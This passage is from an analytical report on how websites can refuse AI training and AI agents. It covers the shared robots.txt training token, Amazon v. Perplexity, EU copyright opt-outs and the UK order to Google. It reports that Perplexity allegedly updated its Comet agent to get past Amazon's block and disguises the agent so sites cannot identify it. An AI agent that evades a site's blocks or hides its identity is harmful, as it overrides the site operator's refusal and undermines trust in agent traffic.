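The second line uses AIPREF's draft syntax, the third uses Cloudflare's, and the last two use Kelley's. The first two formats let the theatre allow search and refuse training in a single line. Kelley's draft has no token for search, so the theatre would have to allow it by leaving out any rule that blocks search crawlers from its listings.

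Kelley's version is more dependable in other respects. It applies to every company that supports it, including one whose crawler has its own group elsewhere in the file. It also covers the booking pages the theatre has closed to crawlers, whereas Illyes and Thomson's attaches no preference to pages that crawlers may not fetch. This could matter if a company got a copy of one of those pages from somebody else.

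The policy token gives the theatre a seventh place to put its ban on training, and it is the only one that four major AI companies have promised to read.

### What each company promised

The companies' commitments differ in both timing and scope.

| Company | When support begins | What the shared opt-out will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training |
| Google | "Early 2027" | Training, and grounding in Gemini Apps and on Vertex AI |
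| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has started | Training, as Kelley's draft describes it |

Kelley announced Anthropic's commitment in an email to the AIPREF mailing list. He wrote that the company had "already started implementing support for this draft" and that support across all its services would take time. Cooper writes that all four companies committed to deploying the signal by 2027, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named a year.

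OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says that the company's existing crawler controls will continue to apply. It does not explain what happens if those controls conflict with the new signal. For example, a site might use the signal to refuse training but have an older rule that allows GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, by name. That rule could be a deliberate exception for OpenAI, or the site may have forgotten to remove it. OpenAI has promised more details when it introduces the signal.

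If a site uses the token to refuse training but does not mention Google-Extended, Google will act "as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended", according to a post by John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). If the site does mention Google-Extended, that more specific rule applies.

This treatment has a drawback for the theatre because Google-Extended controls both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps and on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. If the theatre refuses training through the shared token, Gemini can no longer use Google's index of the theatre's pages to answer a question about Saturday's plays. The theatre could restore grounding by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that would also allow training. Google's documentation describes no way to control the two separately.

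Google's interpretation therefore goes further than the preference the theatre expressed. Kelley's token borrows AIPREF's definition of training, and AIPREF's vocabulary would put grounding under `ai-use`. Google probably chose this approach because it already had a switch that covered both training and grounding. This may please a newspaper that wants to avoid both uses, but will not help a theatre that wants publicity.

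The token does not affect a site's place in Google Search or remove the site from AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features within Search. Google has a separate control for those features in Search Console, its service for site owners. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reported that Google would test this control with a small group of sites in the UK before offering it worldwide.

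### Microsoft's separate setting for answers

Microsoft has separate controls for training and grounding, so a publisher can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Pages allow grounding by default, but a site can refuse it altogether or choose `DisallowExtended`, which permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses.

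The middle setting, `DisallowExtended`, would keep a site's pages out of Web IQ, Microsoft's search service for agents, but would not prevent an agent from visiting the site directly. Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft gibt die Agenten-Suche Web IQ für Azure-Kunden frei* that Microsoft has opened Web IQ to all customers of Azure, its cloud platform.

Microsoft also lets a site set a training preference for an individual page, which overrides robots.txt there. This adds an eighth place to the theatre's list, though only Microsoft has said it will read the page-level preference.

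The new settings replace NoArchive and NoCache, two older page tags that sites have used to restrict how Microsoft's AI products use their content. Publishers that rely on the tags have several dates to remember:

- On 15 December 2026, Microsoft opens a temporary grounding setting for sites that still use the old tags.
- On 1 February 2027, it starts to honour the new preferences as it crawls.
- On 1 March 2027, the old tags stop counting as AI opt-outs.
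- On 30 September 2027, the temporary setting expires.

According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects one of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it ignores every NoArchive and NoCache tag on that site. He advises publishers to convert all their tagged pages before they set any new preference, but he also tells sites to add the shared training token immediately. Microsoft has adopted that token as a training preference, so adding it may be enough to make Microsoft ignore the old tags. A newspaper that used NoArchive to stay out of Copilot's answers could then unintentionally open its articles to grounding by refusing training. Setting the grounding preferences first, or at the same time, would be safer.

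### Meta and the other companies that did not join

Meta was not part of the October announcement, and its new commercial terms took effect the same day. Sasson's publication, Technical SEO News, reported that the terms give Meta the right to crawl the site of any business that uses its products and to train AI on it. The publication recommended blocking Meta-ExternalAgent, one of Meta's crawlers.

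If the theatre advertises on Facebook, it may therefore have agreed to something its robots.txt disallows. AIPREF's vocabulary draft would not help much, because under it a contract is expected to prevail over a machine-readable preference unless the contract provides otherwise. A manager could easily accept the terms to buy an advert without connecting them with the theatre's website.

ByteDance, whose Bytespider crawler largely ignored robots.txt in academic tests, was not among the four companies either. The shared token will therefore mostly help operators deal with companies that already offer an opt-out, by sparing them from learning the name of each participating company's crawler. It does little about the crawlers that cause the most complaints.

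### Criticism of what the companies left out

Cooper mainly criticizes the companies for offering a preference about training when the more contested question is what AI systems do with pages as they answer users. She finds it notable that the draft has no token for search, since Google and Microsoft account for almost the entire web search market. She thinks they could have made it simple for a site to accept search and refuse training.

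A site can already get close to this by admitting search crawlers and adding the training token. A search token would add more if it used AIPREF's definition of search, which excludes summaries. A newspaper could then combine it with a refusal of `ai-use` to ask every search engine to link to its articles without using them to write an answer. Google and Microsoft each offer controls over AI answers, but a publisher has to find and configure them separately, which is the inconvenience the companies set out to remove for training.

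The companies reply that they started with the part that was ready. Mueller wrote that the token gives sites the benefit of the IETF's definition of training while discussions continue on the rest of the vocabulary. He presented it as a response to publishers, civil society groups and regulators, and noted that it is consistent with the EU's code of practice for AI models, which recognises robots.txt. This is a reasonable defence of the order of the work, but it would be more convincing if the companies had also committed to adopting the group's eventual definition of AI use, which could affect their products much more.

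Cooper also describes OpenAI's contributions to the group as minimal, while people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have taken an active part. OpenAI said that supporting the signal "strengthens our continued participation in the IETF standards discussions".

### What remains for the working group

Kelley's draft is an individual submission, so it has no formal standing at the IETF. AIPREF had not considered it by 4 November and does not appear to have decided on it since. Cooper expects a long discussion. The group could adopt the draft or add the policy token to its own attachment draft.

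The draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless Kelley posts a new version. By then, Microsoft should have been honouring the token for three months, and Google should have started if it keeps to its schedule. Cooper thinks the token could become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides. If AIPREF later chose a different name or syntax, site owners who had published the token would have to edit their files, and the companies would have to support both versions or break their promise to honour the token.

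The group has more influence over what the token means. The four companies took their definition of training from its vocabulary, and that definition is still open to revision. They don't have to accept a modest change, but rejecting one would be awkward because they cited the group's work in support of their plan.

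## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a site can refuse a user's agent

In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon probably could not use anti-hacking law to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it was the first federal appeals court to consider how such a law applies to AI agents. Perplexity knew that Amazon did not want the agent there, because Amazon had told it so repeatedly. The dispute was therefore about whether a site's refusal has legal force against an agent that a customer has chosen to use.

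### From warnings to a lawsuit

According to Amazon's complaint, the dispute began in November 2024, when a Perplexity feature called Buy with Pro placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon first detected Comet, Perplexity's web browser, in August 2025. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can search for products and buy them.

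On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. The complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get past it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, then sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. In the letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising the agent, endangering customers' data and making shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery.

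Amazon wanted the Assistant to name itself in the User-Agent line of its requests. Perplexity refused, and it had a practical reason. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), Amazon had said it would use the name to block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney considered the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems. It also required Perplexity to delete customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

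Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and it never took effect. A three-judge panel vacated it on 4 August. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

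Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

### How Comet works

The August ruling depends on which computer contacts Amazon. Suppose a customer who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a phone charger:

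1. Comet runs on the customer's computer. Like any browser, it requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular charger.
4. The Assistant clicks, and the customer's browser requests the next page from Amazon.

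Perplexity's servers determine what the Assistant clicks, but the court found that they never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address. Amazon replied that the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it.

Both comparisons are incomplete. Unlike a feature that fills in an address, the Assistant decides which product to open, but it does nothing until a customer gives it a task. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in itself. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

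### What counts as access

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to access. To sue under the provision Amazon used, a company must also show that the defendant obtained information and that there were losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Judge Milan Smith began his opinion with the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court had defined in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder. Perplexity's servers did not enter Amazon's, so Smith considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. He concluded that it had not, because the customer had entered with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute's "whoever" refers to a person and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory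 purposes".

*Van Buren* also held that people do not break the CFAA when they use information for an improper purpose, as long as they may lawfully see it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the Amazon ruling as part of the same trend of courts confining the law to actual intrusion.

The harder precedent for Perplexity was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Chesney was the first to apply that case's framework to AI agents. Power Ventures ran a service that acted on Facebook for people who had shared their passwords with it. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw the company's access even though its users had consented, and that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter violated the CFAA. Amazon had also sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter.

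Smith pointed out that *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorisation. The court in that case had assumed, without examining the point, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. He also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court's decision about a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than collect such data, but it also involves no direct contact between the developer's servers and the site's.

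| Case | How the software worked | Who accessed the site |
|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | A company caused messages to be sent on Facebook for users who had shared their passwords | The court assumed that the company did |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | A browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user | Not the company |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | An agent in the user's browser followed instructions from the company's servers | Probably the user, not the company |

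Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil suits under the CFAA because the statute has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA, its customers might have committed a crime by helping, and Smith doubted that Congress intended this.

The court treated the claim under California's CDAFA in much the same way, but that part of the ruling is less convincing. The CDAFA also covers "causing to be accessed", and Perplexity's servers choose which pages the browser requests next. The court accepted that the CDAFA defines access more broadly, but held that the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and that person was the user.

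The judges also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They reasoned that if the Assistant made shopping worse, customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen, and they found that Amazon had offered only limited evidence of a security risk.

### Agents on a developer's own servers

The result might be different for an agent such as Anthropic's Claude-Agent, which works in a browser that its developer hosts, because the developer's machines contact the site directly. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether that would count as access by the developer, and *Power Ventures* is still binding in the circuit. A developer whose servers log in with customers' passwords after a site has told it to stop is probably taking a serious legal risk.

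Perplexity's earlier Buy with Pro feature also looks riskier than Comet. If Perplexity placed orders through accounts it managed, as the complaint alleges, the company would struggle to argue that only the customer had entered Amazon's systems.

This distinction makes little sense from the theatre's point of view, because an agent that holds ten seats and never pays does the same damage whether its browser runs on a customer's laptop or in a data centre. The ruling may also encourage designs that are harder for sites to recognise. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their tools visit. A developer that follows this advice will move its agent into the customer's browser, where the agent's requests look much like the customer's.

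The court also left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself would be accessing the site. ZwillGen expects this question to matter more as agents become more autonomous (*Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). When a customer asks for a charger and watches the Assistant find one, it is natural to say that she is visiting Amazon. That description fits less well if she asks an agent to buy theatre tickets whenever a good play comes up and then forgets the request for six months.

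### What the ruling did not decide

The Ninth Circuit considered two statutes and one product, and only to decide whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a temporary order. It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Amazon could still win the case, and other federal appeals courts are free to disagree. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in writing that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic.

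If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, it will also have removed the fact on which the August ruling depended.

Contract law is probably the most promising alternative for sites. In a footnote, the judges wrote that their decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through private terms of service. In an earlier dispute, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA, because the Ninth Circuit held that copying public pages was not access without authorisation. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

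Comet complicates this approach because Amazon's customers are the ones who accept its Conditions of Use. Amazon could close a customer's account for using an agent, but it would be punishing somebody who came to buy something. To reach Perplexity, it would have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or find a claim that does not require a contract between them. Wilson Sonsini lists several other possibilities:

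- Tortious interference is wrongly disrupting someone else's contract or business relationship, for example by encouraging customers to break a site's terms.
- Trespass to chattels is interfering with someone else's property, which could include a server.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around certain technical barriers that protect copyrighted works.

An older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), is closer to the theatre's problem. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses it in a comment published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). As he understands the facts, RMG supplied software that brokers used to grab scarce tickets, and it passed their requests through many network addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether the Amazon ruling means Ticketmaster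 should have pursued only the brokers, or whether the older case suggests Amazon can still beat Perplexity on other grounds. He expects courts to look closely at how much each developer does for its users, which would make cases expensive and their outcomes hard to predict.

### The customer's choice and the shop's control

Perplexity's best argument is that a customer who may shop at Amazon should be free to choose the software that helps her. Her browser already blocks pop-ups and fills in forms without the shop's permission. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity argued that companies have no right to discriminate between users based on the AI they choose, and that a person's agent works for her and "certainly not for Amazon".

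The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised a broader objection to the March injunction. To check whether a site shows different housing offers to different people, researchers may create test accounts with different races or genders. EFF warned that under the district court's approach, a company could turn such research into a crime by sending a letter. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a similar point about tools that journalists use with account holders' consent.

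This is a strong argument against using a criminal law to enforce a shop's preferences, but a weaker one for requiring a shop to serve every agent. Amazon runs the store, and its spokesperson said that outside applications should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants. The comparison fits a service that places orders through its own accounts better than a browser that a customer uses with her own account, but the point about openness applies to both.

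The theatre might welcome Comet and only want to show Comet's users an extra page before payment. Because Perplexity disguises the Assistant, no site has that option, even if it doesn't want to block the Assistant.

Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself so that Amazon could exclude it. Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude the agent. It offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me that shops across other brands (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity says that Amazon cares more about showing customers adverts than about making shopping easier. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet and not merely its back end.

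Under a fair compromise, agents would have to identify themselves, and sites could refuse them only for a concrete reason, such as fraud or server load. Pattison and colleagues' test for restrictions on agents would support the limit on refusals. The August ruling requires neither identification nor a concrete reason for refusal, so the arms race Pattison and colleagues describe is likely to continue.

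### What a posted rule would need behind it

Amazon's dispute with Meta shows that a large site can block an agent without using the CFAA. Meta released its AI agent Muse in September 2026 and declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon from it. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. According to Constantin, customers saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns.

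Amazon could not have expressed this refusal in robots.txt, because a rule in that file needs a program's name and Muse had none to list (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Modern Retail found that Amazon's file did name ChatGPT-User, but OpenAI has since said that robots.txt may not apply to that program. Manic also treats the CFAA as no longer available to Amazon. That is true for agents built like Comet, but Amazon might still use the law against an agent that contacts its site from the developer's own servers.

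A clearer file would have made no difference in Perplexity's case. Perplexity had already received several warnings and a lawyer's letter, which are harder to overlook than a line in robots.txt. Hacking law did not make those warnings enforceable, so it would not have made the same refusal enforceable in a file. A posted rule of this kind must be backed by a contract, a technical block or another law.

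Amazon's customers enter a contract when they open an account and accept its terms. Nobody clicks "I agree" on robots.txt or agent-permissions.json, and the August ruling does not settle whether such a file could form a contract. The theatre could try to link its file to a contract by adding a condition to its terms of sale that customers may use only agents that follow its published rules. If an agent then paid without approval, the theatre could argue that the customer had broken those terms, although it would be unlikely to want to sue over two seats.

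The file could also serve as evidence that a developer knew the theatre had refused its agent. The theatre cannot write to every developer, but its server log would show which programs had fetched its rules. That record might help the theatre if a court cared about the developer's knowledge, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Power Ventures*. Unfortunately, it would also give cautious developers a reason not to read the file.

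To block an agent by technical means, a site must first recognise it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, so Amazon must have found another way to recognise it. Few theatres could do that, and Perplexity allegedly got around Amazon's own barrier in a day. Requiring a login does not solve the problem either. Ropes & Gray suggest that the CFAA gives most protection to data behind technical barriers such as passwords, but Comet gets past the password with a customer who is entitled to log in. A robots.txt file would be an even weaker barrier, because its own standard states that it is not meant to serve as one.

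Congress or a state could pass another law requiring agents to identify themselves, or requiring developers to obey refusals in a particular format. Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in legislation on AI agents.

Relying on contracts alone would put the burden on customers. Goldman worries that if sites add more restrictions to their terms, people could face legal trouble for not checking whether each site permitted their visit. Almost nobody reads such terms before buying a theatre ticket. An agent could quickly check them and warn its user, but only if the site stated them in a format the agent's developer had chosen to support.

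## European copyright and competition law: when a developer must heed a signal

In the European Union, a line in robots.txt can have legal force, at least against copying, because of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. A developer then needs the rightsholder's authorisation to mine the work, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

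If the theatre says nothing, developers may therefore copy its programme notes for mining without asking. AIPREF's draft, by contrast, treats silence as an unknown preference. The right to refuse belongs to the copyright owner, who may not be the site operator. A press photo on the theatre's home page could belong to the photographer, and robots.txt cannot show who owns what. Research organisations have a separate exception in Article 3, which applies even if the owner refuses.

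### The duty on AI developers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents, to have a policy for complying with copyright law. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to any company that places such a model on the EU market. Under Article 53(1)(c), the policy must cover finding and obeying refusals made under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

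A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Cooper describes the signatories as most of the largest American and European model companies. Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), a think tank's reply to a Commission survey, reproduces what they promise about crawlers that collect training data:

- The crawlers will follow robots.txt as the IETF standardised it, and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable.
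- The companies will obey other machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted. They will also obey state-of-the-art protocols that rightsholders use widely and that an EU process has generally agreed on.
- The companies will publish details of their crawlers and opt-out measures, and let rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes.

The first promise gives the IETF more influence than it usually has through its voluntary standards. If AIPREF's `Content-Usage` line becomes part of robots.txt, signatories will already have promised to obey it.

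The training token that four companies backed in October is in a weaker position. Because it names no crawler, a signatory outside the four could ignore it and still follow the current standard. A rightsholder could reply that the token still counts under Article 4(3) because it is machine-readable and the code leaves rightsholders free to refuse in any appropriate manner.

Companies that have not signed the code have the same legal duty, and the AI Office supervises them too, but they have more room to argue about how to meet that duty.

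The AI Act also gives the theatre a little help in finding out whether its pages were used for training, which its server log cannot show. Developers must publish a summary of their training data that names their crawlers and lists the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A theatre with a few dozen pages would probably not appear on either list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightsholders who ask about a particular domain.

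### Whether a sentence is machine-readable

Many sites, including most of those that prohibited scraping in the ScrapeBench test, forbid automated copying only in their terms of service. Their legal position in Europe depends on whether a sentence in ordinary language counts as machine-readable, and courts in Hamburg have given opposite answers in the same case.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website in 2021. LAION was building a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. A plain-English notice on the agency's site prohibited automated downloading and scraping.

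The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, so it did not have to decide whether the agency's refusal was valid. It still considered the wording machine-readable. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court reasoned that what counts as machine-readable depends on the technology available, and that programs can now interpret ordinary text.

LAION won again on appeal on 10 December 2025, but the Higher Regional Court, unlike the lower court, held that the agency's ordinary-language wording was not machine-readable in 2021. The agency's refusal was therefore invalid and the general mining exception applied, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether the exception also covers later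 training of a generative model on the dataset. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Amsterdam District Court had already taken a strict view in October 2024, when it required metadata, tags or other technical means in a dispute over a news service that reused publishers' feeds, according to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*.

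The Hamburg appeal ruling may not last, because it assessed a refusal against the technology of 2021, before large language models were widely available. Current models can readily interpret "you may not use bots", and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same result on otherwise identical facts from 2025.

Even with better models, it remains difficult for software to find the sentence and work out what it covers. The agency's wording did not mention text and data mining, and the appeal court observed that it needed interpretation. According to Wolters Kluwer, LAION had argued that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can locate, understand and classify it without risk of error. That standard is probably too strict, since people and programs misread robots.txt as well. But LAION was right that scale matters. A crawler can find robots.txt at the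 same address on every site and interpret it with a few lines of code, whereas checking terms of service means finding the right page on millions of sites and running a model on each one.

For now, relying on a sentence alone is risky. It might succeed against a developer who copies the theatre's pages today, but only one of these three rulings favours it, and the outcome of that case did not depend on the point. The theatre should refuse training in robots.txt and add a sentence to its terms that mentions text and data mining by name.

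### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret Article 4 in *Like Company v Google*, and the Commission has said it expects a ruling. A Hungarian publisher sued Google over Gemini, which retrieves news articles and uses them to answer questions. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether the mining exception covers training a language model.

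The judges may not answer the questions about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an advisory opinion issued on 3 November, recommended that they declare those questions inadmissible because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on this publisher's articles. If they agree, developers will have to wait for another case to learn the scope of Article 4.

Szpunar's advice on the other questions is more relevant to AI assistants. He concluded that a chatbot can, in certain circumstances, infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves their articles in real time and reuses them in an answer (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). This is much the same use that AIPREF's members have been unable to define. But only press publishers hold this right, so it would not protect the theatre's listings.

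### The search for a list of accepted protocols

The code's second promise depends on general agreement about which protocols signatories should obey, and the Commission has been seeking it. From 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, it surveyed rightsholders, AI companies and others about seven candidates besides robots.txt, all of which came from a study by the EU's intellectual property office.

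| Candidate | Where it records a refusal | Condition in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | On the website | Limited use, mainly by news publishers close to its development |
| C2PA assertions | In a media file's metadata | Well documented, but little used for opt-outs |
| Spawning's ai.txt | On the website | Apparently unmaintained |
| Spawning's Do Not Train registry | In a central database | No longer publicly accessible |
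| JPEG Trust | In an image's metadata | Still in development |
| TDM·AI | In a registry, under a code computed from the content | Not yet deployed |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | In a separate record of rights | Early and untested |

Most of these assessments come from Open Future. Its respondent, Paul Keller, co-edits AIPREF's vocabulary draft, so he has a stake in a rival approach. The descriptions of JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange come from *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), the response from Bitkom, a German digital industry association. Bitkom is much more hostile to the candidates than Open Future is, but both found that hardly anyone used them. Bitkom put TDMRep's adoption below 3% and knew of fewer than 50 images signed with a C2PA opt-out.

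A robots.txt file applies only to its own site, so there is still good reason to look beyond it. If a fan copies one of the theatre's production photos to a blog, the theatre's robots.txt does not apply there, and the blog's own file may allow every crawler. A refusal in the photo's metadata would stay in the copy, but many websites strip metadata when they compress images. A registry avoids this problem by storing a fingerprint, a code that software computes from the picture itself and can recompute from a copy with another name or format.

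Bitkom warns that with fingerprints or metadata, even a modest error rate would produce huge numbers of false matches across the web, and that neither method proves who owns a work. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, from a technology industry group, says the version of C2PA that the Commission is considering could attach a creator's identity to a file, which is dangerous for a journalist or dissident.

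The Commission planned to publish the list after two workshops. The first took place on 2 June 2026. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, participants from all sides disagreed and the Commission postponed the second. The group also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations. The rules of the process did admit rightsholders' associations and had no category for technology associations. However, every AI company that had signed the code was also invited, so the developers who would have to obey the list could speak for themselves.

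Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written on 19 October, still cited "no agreed standard" as a problem. The Commission does not appear to have published a list since.

### What a list could fix, and what it could make permanent

A list would end much of the guessing about formats. The theatre could choose any protocol on it and know that signatories had promised to check for it, and a developer would have a limited number of protocols to check. The list could also affect providers that haven't signed, since SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* says that they must respect the protocols too.

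But a list of several protocols needs a rule for which one prevails when they conflict. The Disruptive Competition Project gives the example of a site whose TDMRep file refuses all mining while its robots.txt allows GPTBot. TDMRep's basic signal is a yes or no, so it cannot express an exception for one crawler. The theatre can already put its ban on training in eight places, and five of the seven candidates would add new ones. A longer list would create more contradictions for developers to exploit unless the Commission also adopted a rule like AIPREF's, under which the most restrictive preference applies.

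A list could also keep a poor format in use. If the Commission had approved Spawning's ai.txt when it appeared in 2023, developers might now have to check millions of sites for a file that its own creators seem to have abandoned. The Commission intends to review the list at least every two years, which is a sensible precaution, but a protocol would be hard to remove after publishers had marked their whole archives with it.

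The code is meant to prevent this by requiring that a protocol be widely adopted by rightsholders. None of the seven candidates meets that test on the available figures. However, the code allows for differences between cultural sectors, which might help TDMRep among news publishers. The test is also somewhat circular, because rightsholders have little reason to adopt a protocol that no developer has promised to read.

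The Disruptive Competition Project would rather the Commission left the work to the IETF. This would probably produce a better format, and the code already commits signatories to following any successful update of robots.txt. But waiting would benefit AI companies more than publishers, and AIPREF is already late. Four large companies have promised to read the October token, whereas none of the seven candidates has that support. The token arrived nine months after the survey closed, but the Commission could still consider it. Its main limitation is that it covers only the training of generative models, while Article 4(3) lets a rightsholder refuse every kind of mining.

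The Commission has also paid for a study of an EU opt-out registry based on content fingerprints. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the researchers found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented" and concluded that a registry could usefully supplement them. The registry would not settle ownership disputes, so someone else would have to handle cases where people register photos that belong to others.

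The law may change before any of this is ready. The Commission is reviewing the directive and opened a further consultation on copyright and AI in September, as The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported.

### Britain's order to Google

A right to refuse is of little use to a site if refusing would do it too much harm. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) criticises Szpunar's opinion on this ground, arguing that it relies on publishers being able to bargain with Google, when no competition authority has found that they can. A site that blocks Googlebot to stay out of AI answers also loses its visitors from ordinary search.

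Competition law can address this imbalance directly. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose targeted rules called conduct requirements. It imposed the first on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content.

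The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the theatre qualifies just as a newspaper does. The controls must cover both AI features in search, such as AI Overviews, and Google's broader generative AI services.

Google has until early March 2027, nine months in all, to comply. It began testing its Search Console control for AI search features on the day of the announcement, according to Sky News' *Google search given nine months to implement UK 'conduct requirement'* (2026). PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it could offer controls for individual pages but would need the full nine months. Removing content that was already in a model before a site opted out was not feasible.

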